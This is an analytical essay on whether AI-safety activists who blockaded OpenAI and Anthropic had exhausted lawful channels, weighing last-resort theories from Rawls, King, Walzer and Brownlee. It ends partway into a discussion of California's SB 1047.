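# Whether lawful channels for AI safety advocacy have been exhausted

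## The protests against AI companies and the claim that nothing else is left

Since 2024, activists in San Francisco have blocked the entrances of artificial intelligence companies to protest the technology they are building. The best documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, when members of a small group, Stop AI, chained and padlocked OpenAI's front doors and sat down in front of them. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist groups criminal trial* mentions that OpenAI's offices were closed that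 day, so the chain could have stopped very little work.

People who do this commonly say that no lawful option is left, or none that could work in time. Whether they are right is largely a factual question about which legal routes existed when they acted, who had used them, and what resulted.

Civil disobedience means breaking the law publicly and without violence, on grounds of conscience, to change a law or policy. The form at issue here is disruptive protest, which obstructs people or premises, as a sit-in or blockade does. A lawful channel is any legal way to press a demand, including legislation, elections, lobbying, petitions, lawsuits, complaints to regulators and permitted protest. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few large companies build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence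 would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The protesters warn that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that companies are racing to build machines smarter than people, that nobody can prove such a machine will stay safe, and that people might be unable to correct it once it began to act against them. They often quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

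### Who protests, and how

Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, and Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate and abortion-rights protests, founded Stop AI in 2024. They had met through PauseAI, a group with similar fears. Morgan (2026), who interviewed Stop AI's members for the magazine *UnHerd*, reports that the two men bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, and that Stop AI grew out of that. The group demands a permanent, binding international ban on developing AGI and superintelligence. It has stayed small. When one of the February blockaders, the retired computer science teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial in 2026, about 20 members came to the press conference. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that both sent a reporter in response to the group's press release and published a story, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI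 HQ*.

PauseAI asks for a pause in frontier development and keeps its protests lawful. Its code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to comply with applicable laws. The two groups largely agree about the danger but differ over breaking the law, so fear of superintelligence alone does not lead people to break it. That also takes a judgement about lawful means. PauseAI's choice is limited evidence about whether lawful channels are still open. A group may stay lawful because it expects lawful campaigning to work, because it thinks lawbreaking is wrong, or because it worries about its reputation, and only the first motive bears on that question.

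The hunger strikes of 2025 broke no law. On 1 September Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before after internal disputes, began one near the entrance of Anthropic's office. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, and in December police arrested him again at OpenAI's office, for apparently violating a court order to stay away. He had blocked doors before his lawful fast and went back to them afterwards, so his case does not follow the textbook sequence in which a campaigner exhausts lawful means before turning to unlawful ones.

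During 2026 the protests drew in people with other grievances and milder demands. Trazzi led more than 200 people on a lawful march past the San Francisco offices of the AI companies. In August students organised by the youth climate group Sunrise Movement and two allied groups occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. They were protesting about jobs, drinking water and political money as much as AI safety. By Sunrise's count, police arrested 13 of them (Common Dreams, *'Stop Stealing Our Future'*, 2026). On 20 October a new nonprofit called Irreplaceable held lawful rallies in 50 American cities and campuses. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters and dozens sat or stood in the doorway. Police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors (Pho, *S.F.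 protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026).

The condition examined here concerns only non-violent lawbreaking, not violence or threats. Those have come up once in Stop AI's history, in November 2025, when Kirchner struck the group's new leader, Matthew Hall, in a dispute over money and message and reportedly told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner, a member warned the police, and OpenAI locked down its offices. PauseAI also condemned his conduct. Nobody in either group has argued that the failure of lawful channels would excuse an attack on a person.

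### The last-resort condition and the protesters' answer to it

Many writers on civil disobedience accept a last-resort condition, under which protesters may break the law only when lawful means have failed or would be futile. They reason that in a state where people can vote, organise and sue, lawbreaking harms others and the law itself, and protesters should not cause that harm if a legal route would have worked. Philosophers disagree about whether campaigners must have tried every lawful means or whether it is enough that no reasonable one remains.

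The blockaders have spoken mostly about urgency. Before he locked OpenAI's door, Reichstadter told the crowd, "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action". Kaufmyn made the case most fully at a press conference in November 2025, in remarks that KQED recorded. She said that she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and so had decided that "we need to do everything we can to stop this". A year later Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the people in Anthropic's doorway, said the technology was already out of control and concluded, "Now, we have to take nonviolent direct action" (Focal News, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026).

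This is an argument about time. If extinction may be one to three years off, a statute that takes four years to pass and two more to come into force is no alternative, even if it is certain to pass. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the forecast, and Stop AI's own people have not all agreed on that. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Remmelt Ellen (2024), one of the group's organisers, wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense to him. He thought extinction was more than 99% likely, but over the long term. Someone with that view has a strong reason to want AI stopped, but much less reason to say that legislation would come too late.

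Other statements claim that lawful channels exist on paper but the industry controls them. When he ended his hunger strike, Reichstadter wrote of a conspiracy flourishing under the protection of the "corrupt and inept governments of this world". Raya Gupta, a student organiser at the Washington sit-in, complained that "our elections keep getting bought by Big Tech". She had specific spending in mind, since observers expected Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours the AI industry, to spend $200 million on the midterm elections. Spending on that scale is evidence that the contest is unequal, but showing that the channels are closed would require some record of how candidates, bills and voters fared against the money.

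None of these speakers lists the lawful means that the group had tried before February 2025, though a speech through a bullhorn may not leave room for such a list. A reader asked for something similar in a comment on Ellen's post. Ellen had explained that a small group at the gate could make trouble for OpenAI and draw public attention to the recklessness of AI companies. The reader objected that the post was mostly about the probability of extinction and left others to work out the value of disruptive protest. The reader suggested that a proper case for barricading needed to establish that safety does not happen by default, that advocacy is needed as well as technical work, and that effective advocacy needs disruption. For the last point, the reader first listed the ways in which "working entirely within ordinary democratic channels can get delayed or derailed".

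Ellen accepted this outline but declined to fill it in. He replied that he and Kirchner were swamped and had no time for a neat public write-up. The best he could do was point to cases where civil disobedience had worked, such as the British climate group Just Stop Oil and the Children's March of the American civil rights movement. Those cases show that civil disobedience can work, but not whether lobbying or a lawsuit would have worked too. Ellen was overworked, so his failure to write the argument is poor evidence that nobody could have written it. But the exchange does show that in October 2024, four months before the door was chained, the group had been asked directly for this part of its case and had not made it.

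A later comment in the same thread is more open about the source of the premise. Summarising the ideas of Roger Hallam, the founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, the commenter writes that the model of disruptive protest "assumes that the democratic system is insufficient, ineffective, or corrupted". On this view, persuading a passive majority will not change policy, so a committed minority has to build enough pressure to force changes that voting alone would not bring about in a reasonable time. The commenter disagreed with Hallam on several points, most strongly in arguing that moderates also get results, within limits that radicals help to set, and that the two therefore need to work together.

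The closest thing to evidence in Stop AI's announcement was a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. The group accused OpenAI and the government of disregarding the will of the people. Ellen himself weakened this argument by saying he expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue, since answering a pollster commits nobody to anything. If he was right, the government had overlooked a mild preference rather than defied an aroused public, and the ordinary democratic work of turning that preference into a demand had yet to be done.

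After her conviction in June 2026, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was shifting its attention from company executives to San Francisco's City Hall, "because, really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the city's supervisors, one of whom she knew from her years as a labour organiser, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. So at least one lawful channel also seemed worth trying to a leading blockader sixteen months after the blockade. She could fairly reply that a city council cannot ban superintelligence, and that a group may use blockades and lawful advocacy at the same time. Ellen had described the barricades partly as a signal to concerned people that they could act and speak out. But if a blockade is meant to make the lawful channels work better, its defenders need to explain why lawful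 publicity would not have done the same, and they can no longer simply say that those channels are exhausted.

### Three demands

Whether nothing else is left depends on what the speaker wants, and the protesters have made three main demands. The first is for safety rules that would let companies keep building frontier AI but require transparency, testing and outside audits, and make companies liable for harm. The second is for a pause, which would halt frontier development for a time. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes Trazzi's version of the pause as an international agreement, including China, under which training of larger models would stop, existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety. The third, made by Stop AI, is for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

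People with all of these views often attend the same protest. KQED's *Four Arrested in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some protesters there in November 2026 called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. Such a ban would outlaw one line of research, making it stricter than a testing rule but narrower than the ban Stop AI wants. Others at the protest wanted lawmakers to set rules for the whole industry. Participants in the October walkout asked for a pause so that the public and Congress could decide on rules, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Their demand makes the pause a means to safety rules rather than an alternative to them.

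The difference matters in the California legislature, which can require a company that does business in the state to publish its safety plans and report serious accidents. For a campaigner who wants such rules, a bill in Sacramento is a real channel, whatever its chances in a given year. But the legislature cannot enact a permanent international ban, because a state cannot make treaties with foreign governments or bind laboratories in London and Beijing. A company facing a ban only in California could also move its research elsewhere. The legislature could help supporters of an international ban only indirectly, by setting an example or adding to the pressure on Washington. Neither the passage nor the defeat of a safety bill in California therefore settles whether those supporters have lawful options left.

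### The channels and their dates

The date of a protest matters as well. Twenty-one months separate the chain on OpenAI's door from the sit-in at Anthropic's, and a channel that looked blocked on the first occasion may have opened by the second, or the reverse. These are the lawful channels to examine:

- **State legislatures in the United States:** from the veto of California's safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 to its successor SB 53 in September 2025 and the laws that followed.
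- **Congress and the White House:** from the attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws to the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.
- **The European Union:** the AI Act, in force since August 2024, whose duties begin in stages.
- **International summits:** from Bletchley Park in November 2023 to New Delhi in February 2026, with the voluntary promises that companies made along the way.
- **Petitions, lobbying and lawful protest:** from the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause, to the walkout of October 2026.

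Kaufmyn pleaded necessity at her trial in 2026, so one issue in the case was whether she had a legal alternative.

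## Two readings of last resort

Most modern discussion of the last-resort condition goes back to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. The relevant passages, excerpted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, deal only with a "nearly just" democracy, meaning a society whose institutions are fair on the whole but which has some serious injustices. Rawls saw no difficulty with non-violent opposition to an unjust and corrupt system. The problem is harder for a citizen of a working democracy, whose duty to comply with laws made by a legislative majority conflicts with the duty to oppose injustice.

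Rawls gave three conditions for civil disobedience in such a society. The wrong should be substantial and clear. Protesters should already have made their case by normal means, in good faith, and failed. If many groups have equally good grounds for breaking the law, and acting all at once would damage the constitution, they should coordinate. The second is the last-resort condition, and Rawls's wording is milder than that phrase suggests.

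He writes that civil disobedience is a last resort and that "we should be sure that it is necessary", but he does not say that legal means must have been exhausted. People can always repeat an appeal, and "free speech is always possible". The condition depends on how the majority has responded so far. The political parties may have shown themselves indifferent, legislators may have ignored attempts at repeal, and lawful demonstrations may have achieved nothing. If past efforts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic", protesters may reasonably think further attempts would be fruitless, and they have met the condition.

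Rawls called this a presumption and allowed that some cases may be so extreme that nobody has a duty to start with legal means alone. His example is a legislature that outlaws the religion of a weak minority. Nobody could expect that minority to rely on normal procedures, because the legislature has already shown hostile aims. A legislature that has been slow to regulate AI has not shown such aims. A blockader who invokes the exception to prevent human extinction therefore has to argue from the size of the danger alone, and Rawls neither defends that argument nor rules it out.

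Other parts of his account fit the AI protests awkwardly. He allowed people to break trespass laws to present their case, but he distinguished civil disobedience from "militant action and obstruction", which tries to force a change instead of appealing to the majority's sense of justice. Chaining the door of an office that is closed for the day looks like a way of presenting a case, but a sit-in meant to stop a company's work looks more like obstruction. He also thought civil disobedience was usually out of place on questions that depend on theory, statistics and "plain hunch", since the public cannot easily see whether the protesters are right. He had economic policy in mind, but forecasts of AI risk depend on the same things.

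### King and negotiation

Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963) sets out four steps for a non-violent campaign: collect the facts, negotiate, prepare for blows and jail, and only then take direct action. Black leaders in Birmingham, Alabama, had negotiated with the city's merchants, who promised to take down humiliating racial signs in their shops. Most of the signs stayed up, and the few that came down soon returned. The campaigners also postponed their protests twice because of a mayoral election. When King defended the protests, he could say whom he had approached, what they had promised and how they had broken their word.

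King's claim was about one city, where the people with the power to change things had been asked and had not done so. He did not claim that Black Americans had run out of legal options. Civil rights lawyers had won the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools nine years earlier and were still bringing cases. He also described direct action as a way to make a community that refuses to negotiate face the issue, so for him lawbreaking and negotiation belonged to the same campaign. *Expert Report*, by the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee (2023), quotes his complaint about white moderates who constantly advised waiting for a "more convenient season".

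Negotiation makes most sense when the other side can grant the demand. A Birmingham merchant could take down a sign. OpenAI could stop its own research but could not grant a permanent international ban, which advocates would have to seek from legislators and governments. Reichstadter's request to meet Anthropic's chief executive somewhat resembled negotiation, King's second step, but it came after the blockade.

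### Trying everything

On the "tried everything" reading, protesters meet the last-resort condition only when they have attempted every lawful means and all have failed. An outsider can check this fairly easily from a list of what the protesters tried, without having to trust their estimate of what would have worked.

In *Excusing Terror* (2001), an essay for The American Prospect, the political theorist Michael Walzer answered people who excused terrorism on the ground that its perpetrators had run out of options. To reach the last resort, he wrote, one must try everything, "which is a lot of things", and try more than once. A movement cannot give up on politics after one unsuccessful demonstration, because "politics is an art of repetition". Walzer doubted that anyone could produce a plausible list of what terrorists had tried, and he thought that most of them had favoured terror from the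 beginning. He was writing about murder, which he thought no list of earlier attempts could justify, so his standard does not transfer directly to protesters who sit in a doorway, but it is still fair to ask them what they tried and how often.

Walzer rejected the literal reading when he wrote about war, which he thinks is sometimes just. Aloyo's *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* quotes his argument that a literal last resort would make war morally impossible, since "we can never reach lastness", or can never know that we have reached it. Walzer repeated the point in a public conversation, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *Just and Unjust War in the 21st Century* (2017). A government can always send another diplomatic note or ask for another United Nations vote, he said, and "lastness is a metaphysical idea". A country under attack may fight back as its first resort.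 Walzer still opposed the invasion of Iraq. In March 2003 he argued for tighter sanctions instead, because he thought they were a better course, and he did not need a complete list of untried measures to reach that judgment.

The objection is even stronger in a democracy, where legislators introduce new bills every session, elections recur, and agencies keep accepting complaints. Campaigners who had to wait until no lawful option was left would wait for ever. Brownlee argues similarly that if protesters had to show that no lawful means could ever work, civil disobedience would never be permissible, because in a democracy "you can always vote". She thinks that conclusion is absurd given the record of civil disobedience, and her main example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat in 1955. Parks had spent the previous decade working on voter registration and seeking justice for Black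 victims of violence, but she had not exhausted every lawful means. Litigation could still succeed, as the Supreme Court's 1956 ruling against segregated buses showed.

The literal reading is also easy to satisfy in bad faith. Aloyo observes that a government could in theory try diplomacy, sanctions on individuals and comprehensive sanctions within a few hours. A protest group could sign a petition, email a senator, file a complaint with a regulator and hold a permitted march in a single week. Most people would say this group had not seriously tried. To explain why, they would have to estimate how long each method needs and how likely it was to work, and the literal reading was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

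The list of attempts still has some use as evidence. Someone who says that a channel would have failed needs a reason, and the most convincing one is a serious attempt that did fail. Without such an attempt, the claim has to rest on something like the failure of a similar campaign or a legislature's lack of power to grant the demand.

### No reasonable alternative

On the "no reasonable alternative" reading, protesters meet the condition when no remaining lawful means has a reasonable prospect of working in time, whether or not anyone has tried each one. The most detailed work on this idea comes from the theory of just war. *The Condition of Last Resort* makes the general point that the condition's defensibility depends on how one interprets it and on its moral rationale. Aloyo distinguishes four accounts, each of which has a rough counterpart for a blockade:

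| Account | What it requires before war | Counterpart for a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Attempt every peaceful option | Attempt every lawful channel |
| Necessity | Establish that no peaceful option could succeed | Establish that no lawful channel has any chance |
| Reasonable chance | Give adequate time to each peaceful option with a reasonable chance | Give adequate time to each lawful channel with a reasonable chance |
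| Reasonable | As above, but skip options that would do no less harm than war | As above, but skip channels whose delay would do no less harm than the blockade |

The necessity account doesn't require people to try hopeless methods, but it still forbids action if a peaceful method has even a tiny chance of success, and nobody can establish that a chance is exactly zero. The reasonable-chance account avoids both this problem and Walzer's, and is the closest of the four to the "no reasonable alternative" reading.

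Aloyo concludes that just-war theory should drop last resort altogether. He thinks how many innocent people are harmed, and how badly, matters more than whether the means are violent. He imagines a case in which war and economic sanctions are equally likely to succeed, but sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. The first three accounts in the table would require the sanctions. He also imagines that negotiators could have ended the Rwandan genocide in two weeks, while an armed intervention would have killed half as many people as the genocide killed in that time. The same three accounts would forbid the intervention. He thinks the fourth gives the right answer, but only by duplicating the principle of proportionality. In the version he adopts from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, that principle requires the expected benefits to outweigh the harms and people to choose the least harmful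 of the acceptable options. *Last Resort and Proportionality* keeps the term "last resort" but comes close to the same idea, defining it as the least evil means of resistance.

His examples depend on peaceful measures that kill people, or on killing that continues while diplomats talk. Campaigning for a bill kills nobody, so lawful AI advocacy could be the more harmful choice only because of delay, if companies did something irreversible while campaigners waited.

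The argument is also difficult to move from war to sit-ins. War does so much damage that weighing it against the benefits is a real restraint. A sit-in disrupts a company's work for some hours and takes up some police time. If that disruption is compared only with human extinction, the sit-in is worth it at almost any probability, and so are many worse things. The restraint has to come from comparing the sit-in with lawful ways of pursuing the same aim. Hurka's principle includes this comparison, so it hardly matters whether the comparison is called last resort or proportionality, as long as it is included.

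Seth Lazar, from whom Aloyo takes the term "morally weighted harms", made the comparison more exact in "Necessity in Self-Defense and War" (2012). In this weighting, harm counts for less when it falls on people who are responsible for the threat. Lazar does not require the alternatives to be equally effective. A more harmful defence is necessary only if the extra protection it gives the victims justifies the extra harm. By the same reasoning, a lawful campaign may be a reasonable alternative to a sit-in even if it is slightly less likely to work, because the sit-in's greater chance of success must be enough to justify breaking the law.

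Brownlee applied the reading to protest in a report she wrote for the cases of two climate activists, Howard Breen and Melanie Murray, in the provincial court of British Columbia. The court accepted as evidence portions of the report's early pages on the history, meaning and democratic function of civil disobedience. Her discussion of last resort comes later in the report, outside those portions.

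Brownlee takes last resort to mean that people have no reasonable legal alternative, and she judges an alternative mainly by whether it could be effective. An action is absolutely futile if it could never achieve its aim, as standing on one's head could never cure cancer. It is relatively futile if it could work in principle but the crisis will keep outpacing it. Someone who throws water on a burning house one bucket at a time may eventually put the fire out, but only after the house is gone. Brownlee argues that lawful politics can also be relatively futile, even if it slowly changes a government's position, when the crisis grows faster or risks becoming irreversible.

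The AI blockaders' argument about time has this form, since it amounts to a claim that legislation is relatively futile. But AI researchers disagree about whether the danger exists at all, whereas anyone in the street can see that a house is on fire and roughly how fast it is burning.

### Who judges what is reasonable

The main objection to the "no reasonable alternative" reading is that it lets protesters judge their own case, so the more certain they are, the less it restrains them. On this reading, someone who believes that AI will kill everyone next year has no reasonable lawful alternative, whatever the legislature is doing. The same reasoning applies to some opponents of abortion, who have blockaded clinics in the sincere belief that killing was going on inside and that the majority would never listen. Anyone who lets AI protesters rely on their own estimate of the danger must let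 these protesters do the same.

Rawls wrote that an injured minority is tempted to believe its claims are as strong as anyone's, so groups would often be wise to presume that their claims are no stronger than those of others. By that reasoning, someone protesting AI would have to ask whether the constitution could withstand civil disobedience by every group with an equally alarming belief.

Brownlee has a partial answer, because she applies the test of futility only after a separate condition, just cause, which requires a morally urgent situation or a substantial injustice. In her report, she treats the climate crisis as meeting that condition. With AI, the probability and timing of catastrophe are disputed, so the claims that the situation is urgent and that lawful politics is futile both depend on the same contested forecast, and both fail if it is wrong.

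Walzer gave a more general reply when Richard Haass, the Council's president, suggested that estimates of success in war were subjective. He said that all such decisions are judgement calls, but not merely subjective ones, because people have to give reasons to others and appeal to widely accepted criteria. This seems right for sit-ins too. A protester has to make the judgement herself before she acts, but she can tell others which channels she considered, what chance she gave them, by what date they needed to work and why. Others can then disagree with a particular step, which they cannot do if she offers only her conviction that time has run out. Courts that hear a necessity defence apply their own version of the test and do not leave the matter to the defendant alone.

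### When the majority already agrees

Rawls was thinking of a minority whose appeals the majority had rejected or ignored. AI safety campaigners may be in a different position. If most Americans really wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, as the 2023 poll suggested, campaigners did not need to awaken the majority's sense of justice. The obstacle would have been lobbying, committees, vetoes or ordinary slowness. A sympathetic majority is neither immovable nor apathetic, so campaigners would not meet Rawls's condition even if the law they wanted never passed. If the preference was as mild as Ellen thought, the public was closer to apathetic. But Rawls wanted past efforts to have shown that apathy, and in early 2025 few people had yet asked most voters to do anything about AI.

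Theories that tie disobedience to failures of democracy suit this situation better. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits argued in "Democratic Disobedience" (2005) that protesters may break the law to make a political community reconsider a policy that has escaped real democratic engagement. Brownlee draws on him when she says that civil disobedience can correct "democratic deficits" by focusing attention on neglected issues. The political theorist William Smith starts from the ideal of democratic deliberation and reaches a similar position, that disobedience can help when inertia in public debate keeps serious considerations from being heard.

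Arguments of this kind support a demand for a hearing much better than a demand for a particular result. They support a pause for public deliberation, which participants in the October 2026 walkout wanted. They support Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban less well, because a protester who insists on the ban claims to know already what the public should decide.

A lost vote also affects the case for civil disobedience differently in the two theories. If a legislature holds hearings on a pause, debates it openly and votes it down by a large margin, the defeat strengthens the case for Rawls, because it is some evidence that the majority will not be persuaded. For Markovits, it weakens the case, because the protesters have had the democratic engagement they wanted. If a committee chairman instead quietly refuses to schedule the bill, Markovits's argument becomes stronger, while Rawls's gains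 little because the majority has not yet voted.

A legislature that spends three years on hearings, expert evidence and redrafting may be working as it should, so slowness alone is not a democratic failure. Slowness matters to the question of last resort only if the danger would arrive before the legislature acts, and in that case the argument is Brownlee's one about relative futility.

Some philosophers drop the last-resort requirement more directly by defending a moral right to civil disobedience. People do not have to show that other methods have failed before they vote or speak, and on this view they need not show it before civil disobedience either. With such a right, the blockaders could answer the charge that they acted wrongly by skipping a channel. But the right would not establish that they chose well, or that nothing else was left, as they claimed.

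Candice Delmas goes further and defends some uncivil disobedience, which is lawbreaking on principle that may be covert, evade punishment, damage property or give offence. A defender of such acts can keep the last-resort condition by arguing that uncivil disobedience may become the last resort if the majority also overlooks civil disobedience. Rawls himself wrote that if the appeal to the majority fails, people may later consider "forceful resistance".

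This escalation should worry anyone who relies on last resort alone, since the condition sets no limit on how far the steps can go. Brownlee adds a requirement of parsimony, under which a protester's response must be no more severe than is needed to avert the threat, and not significantly more severe than the threat itself. When the threat is human extinction, almost no response would be significantly more severe, so whether a response is allowed depends on whether it is needed. A group that expects extinction and wants to stay non-violent should therefore adopt non-violence as a separate rule.

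### Whose efforts, what evidence, how much success

A person who joins her first sit-in may never have written to a legislator. Brownlee argues that this does not matter. If many other people's lawful efforts have failed, it would be unrealistic to expect hers to make the difference, so the sit-in is as much a last resort for her as for a veteran campaigner. This is sensible because the last-resort condition concerns the state of the lawful channels, not what each protester has tried. It is also fair to small groups, since 20 people could never lobby every legislature themselves.

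But a group that counts the wider movement's failures as its own must count the successes too. If another organisation has won a law that gives the group part of what it wants, the group cannot call legislatures closed, even if it never lobbied one itself. It can also count only efforts that made the same demand. The defeat of a bill on safety testing is weak evidence of how a bill for a pause or a ban would fare.

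Last resort is meant to guide people before they act, so it has to depend on the evidence they could have had then. If a law passes a few months after a blockade, that alone doesn't show that the protesters should have waited. Walzer says that people must act "without certainty and often in ignorance" but with reasons, and in the same conversation he criticised a revisionist account of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war for relying too much on hindsight. Lazar's account of necessity similarly refers to what a reasonable person would judge on the evidence available to the defender.

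So whether a state passed a safety law in September 2025 would not settle whether someone who blocked a door in February had been reasonable to think it unlikely. This standard excuses honest mistakes, but not a failure to look. A protester who missed a relevant pending bill that a short search would have found did not have a reasonable belief that legislation was hopeless. By the next protest, the outcome of that bill is part of the evidence she has to consider.

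Partial success is harder to assess. Brownlee says of a government beginning to act on climate change that "tiny shoots of political will" do not settle the matter, since the crisis may still outpace them. She leaves it to activists, scientists and civil servants to judge whether Canada's governments had begun to show real political will. On her account, one modest law does not keep a channel open if the danger is growing much faster than the laws. Rawls's wording suggests the opposite, because a legislature that has just passed something on the subject is hard to call immovable.

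How much a partial success proves depends on what campaigners are demanding. For those who want safety rules, a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans is direct evidence that the channel works, and a reason to ask next for testing and liability rules. It is weaker evidence for those who want a pause, because it shows that legislators will act against the wishes of some companies, but going from disclosure to stopping work is a large step. It gives supporters of an international ban very little evidence, and some of them may fear that mild rules will make the public think the problem is solved.

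### A worked example

Suppose a group is considering a sit-in now, and a safety bill has a 30% chance of passing within two years. All the numbers here are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that if the bill passes, it does so at the end of the two years and takes effect at once, and that its chances do not depend on when a disaster comes.

On the "tried everything" reading, the group may not hold the sit-in because the bill is still pending, and if the bill fails, the group has to support the next one. If the group supports five successive bills over ten years, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The true figure would be lower, since a legislature that has rejected four bills will probably reject a fifth, but the calculation gives some support to Walzer's remark about repetition.

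On the "no reasonable alternative" reading, the group needs a forecast. It has to multiply the 30% by the chance that no disaster comes first. If a 10% chance of success in time counts as reasonable, the results are these:

| Chance of disaster within two years | Chance that the bill passes in time | "Tried everything" | "No reasonable alternative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29.4% | No sit-in yet | No sit-in yet |
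| 20% | 24% | No sit-in yet | No sit-in yet |
| 90% | 3% | No sit-in yet | Sit-in possible |

Only the forecast differs between rows, since the bill is the same in each, so it matters a lot who makes the forecast. The 10% threshold is also a choice, and a group that set it at 25% would reach a different answer in the middle row.

The last row is marked only "possible" because the sit-in also needs a prospect of success. Suppose the sit-in is meant to win publicity for the bill and would raise the bill's chance of passing from 30% to 32%, while a lawful march would raise it to 31%. The lawbreaking then adds one percentage point, which on Lazar's approach has to justify the harm. With a 90% chance of disaster within two years, this advantage shrinks to a tenth of a point, since the bill will usually come too late either way.

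A very short forecast counts against some forms of disruptive protest as well as against legislation. If a sit-in is meant to work by changing public opinion, recruiting supporters and eventually producing a law, it is as slow as legislation. A protester who expects disaster within a year or two needs a quicker route, such as a company stopping work because of the blockade, and a reason to think this is more likely than a bill passing. Ellen hoped the barricades would encourage concerned people to speak out, which is a slow route but fits his longer forecast.

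### Four questions for each channel

Applying either reading requires a record of what the channels did, which can be established by answering four questions. The first is whether the channel was open on the date of the protest. A channel is open only if the people who run it have the power to grant the demand and will consider it, so a state legislature may be open to a demand for safety rules but not to one for a treaty.

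A channel counts as used if anyone has seriously pressed the relevant demand through it. If nobody has, the claim that it would fail is a prediction, and whoever makes it has to support it with something other than the lack of a response.

Whether lawful channels have been exhausted depends partly on what they yielded for each demand, since a law, a vote, a public hearing and a company's promise are different kinds of result. The difference between a defeat after open debate and a bill that never reached the floor also matters, because the theories of Rawls and Markovits treat them in opposite ways.

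The relevant measure of a serious campaign's length is the time from its start to the date a rule binds the companies, which may be long after a governor or president signs it. Campaigners can then compare that time with how long they think they have.

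## American state laws, from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53 and after

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of frontier AI legally responsible for its safety. The bill is a good test of whether campaigners can persuade a legislature to act on AI safety, because its requirements were demanding and some of California's largest companies fought it. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it less than five months before Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors.

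### What SB 1047 asked for

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training both used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill also covered anyone who trained such a model further, known as fine-tuning, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

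Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety plan. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. The plan had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

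Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

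SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model or using it commercially if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. No later state law contains this prohibition, which was the part of the bill that came closest to a pause. But it did not cover training or testing, so a company that had to keep a dangerous model off the market could still have gone on building the next one.

From January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year, have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. The bill defined such a cluster as one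 capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full theoretical speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

The attorney general could sue over violations and ask the court for damages or an injunction as well as penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

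### The lobbying and the votes

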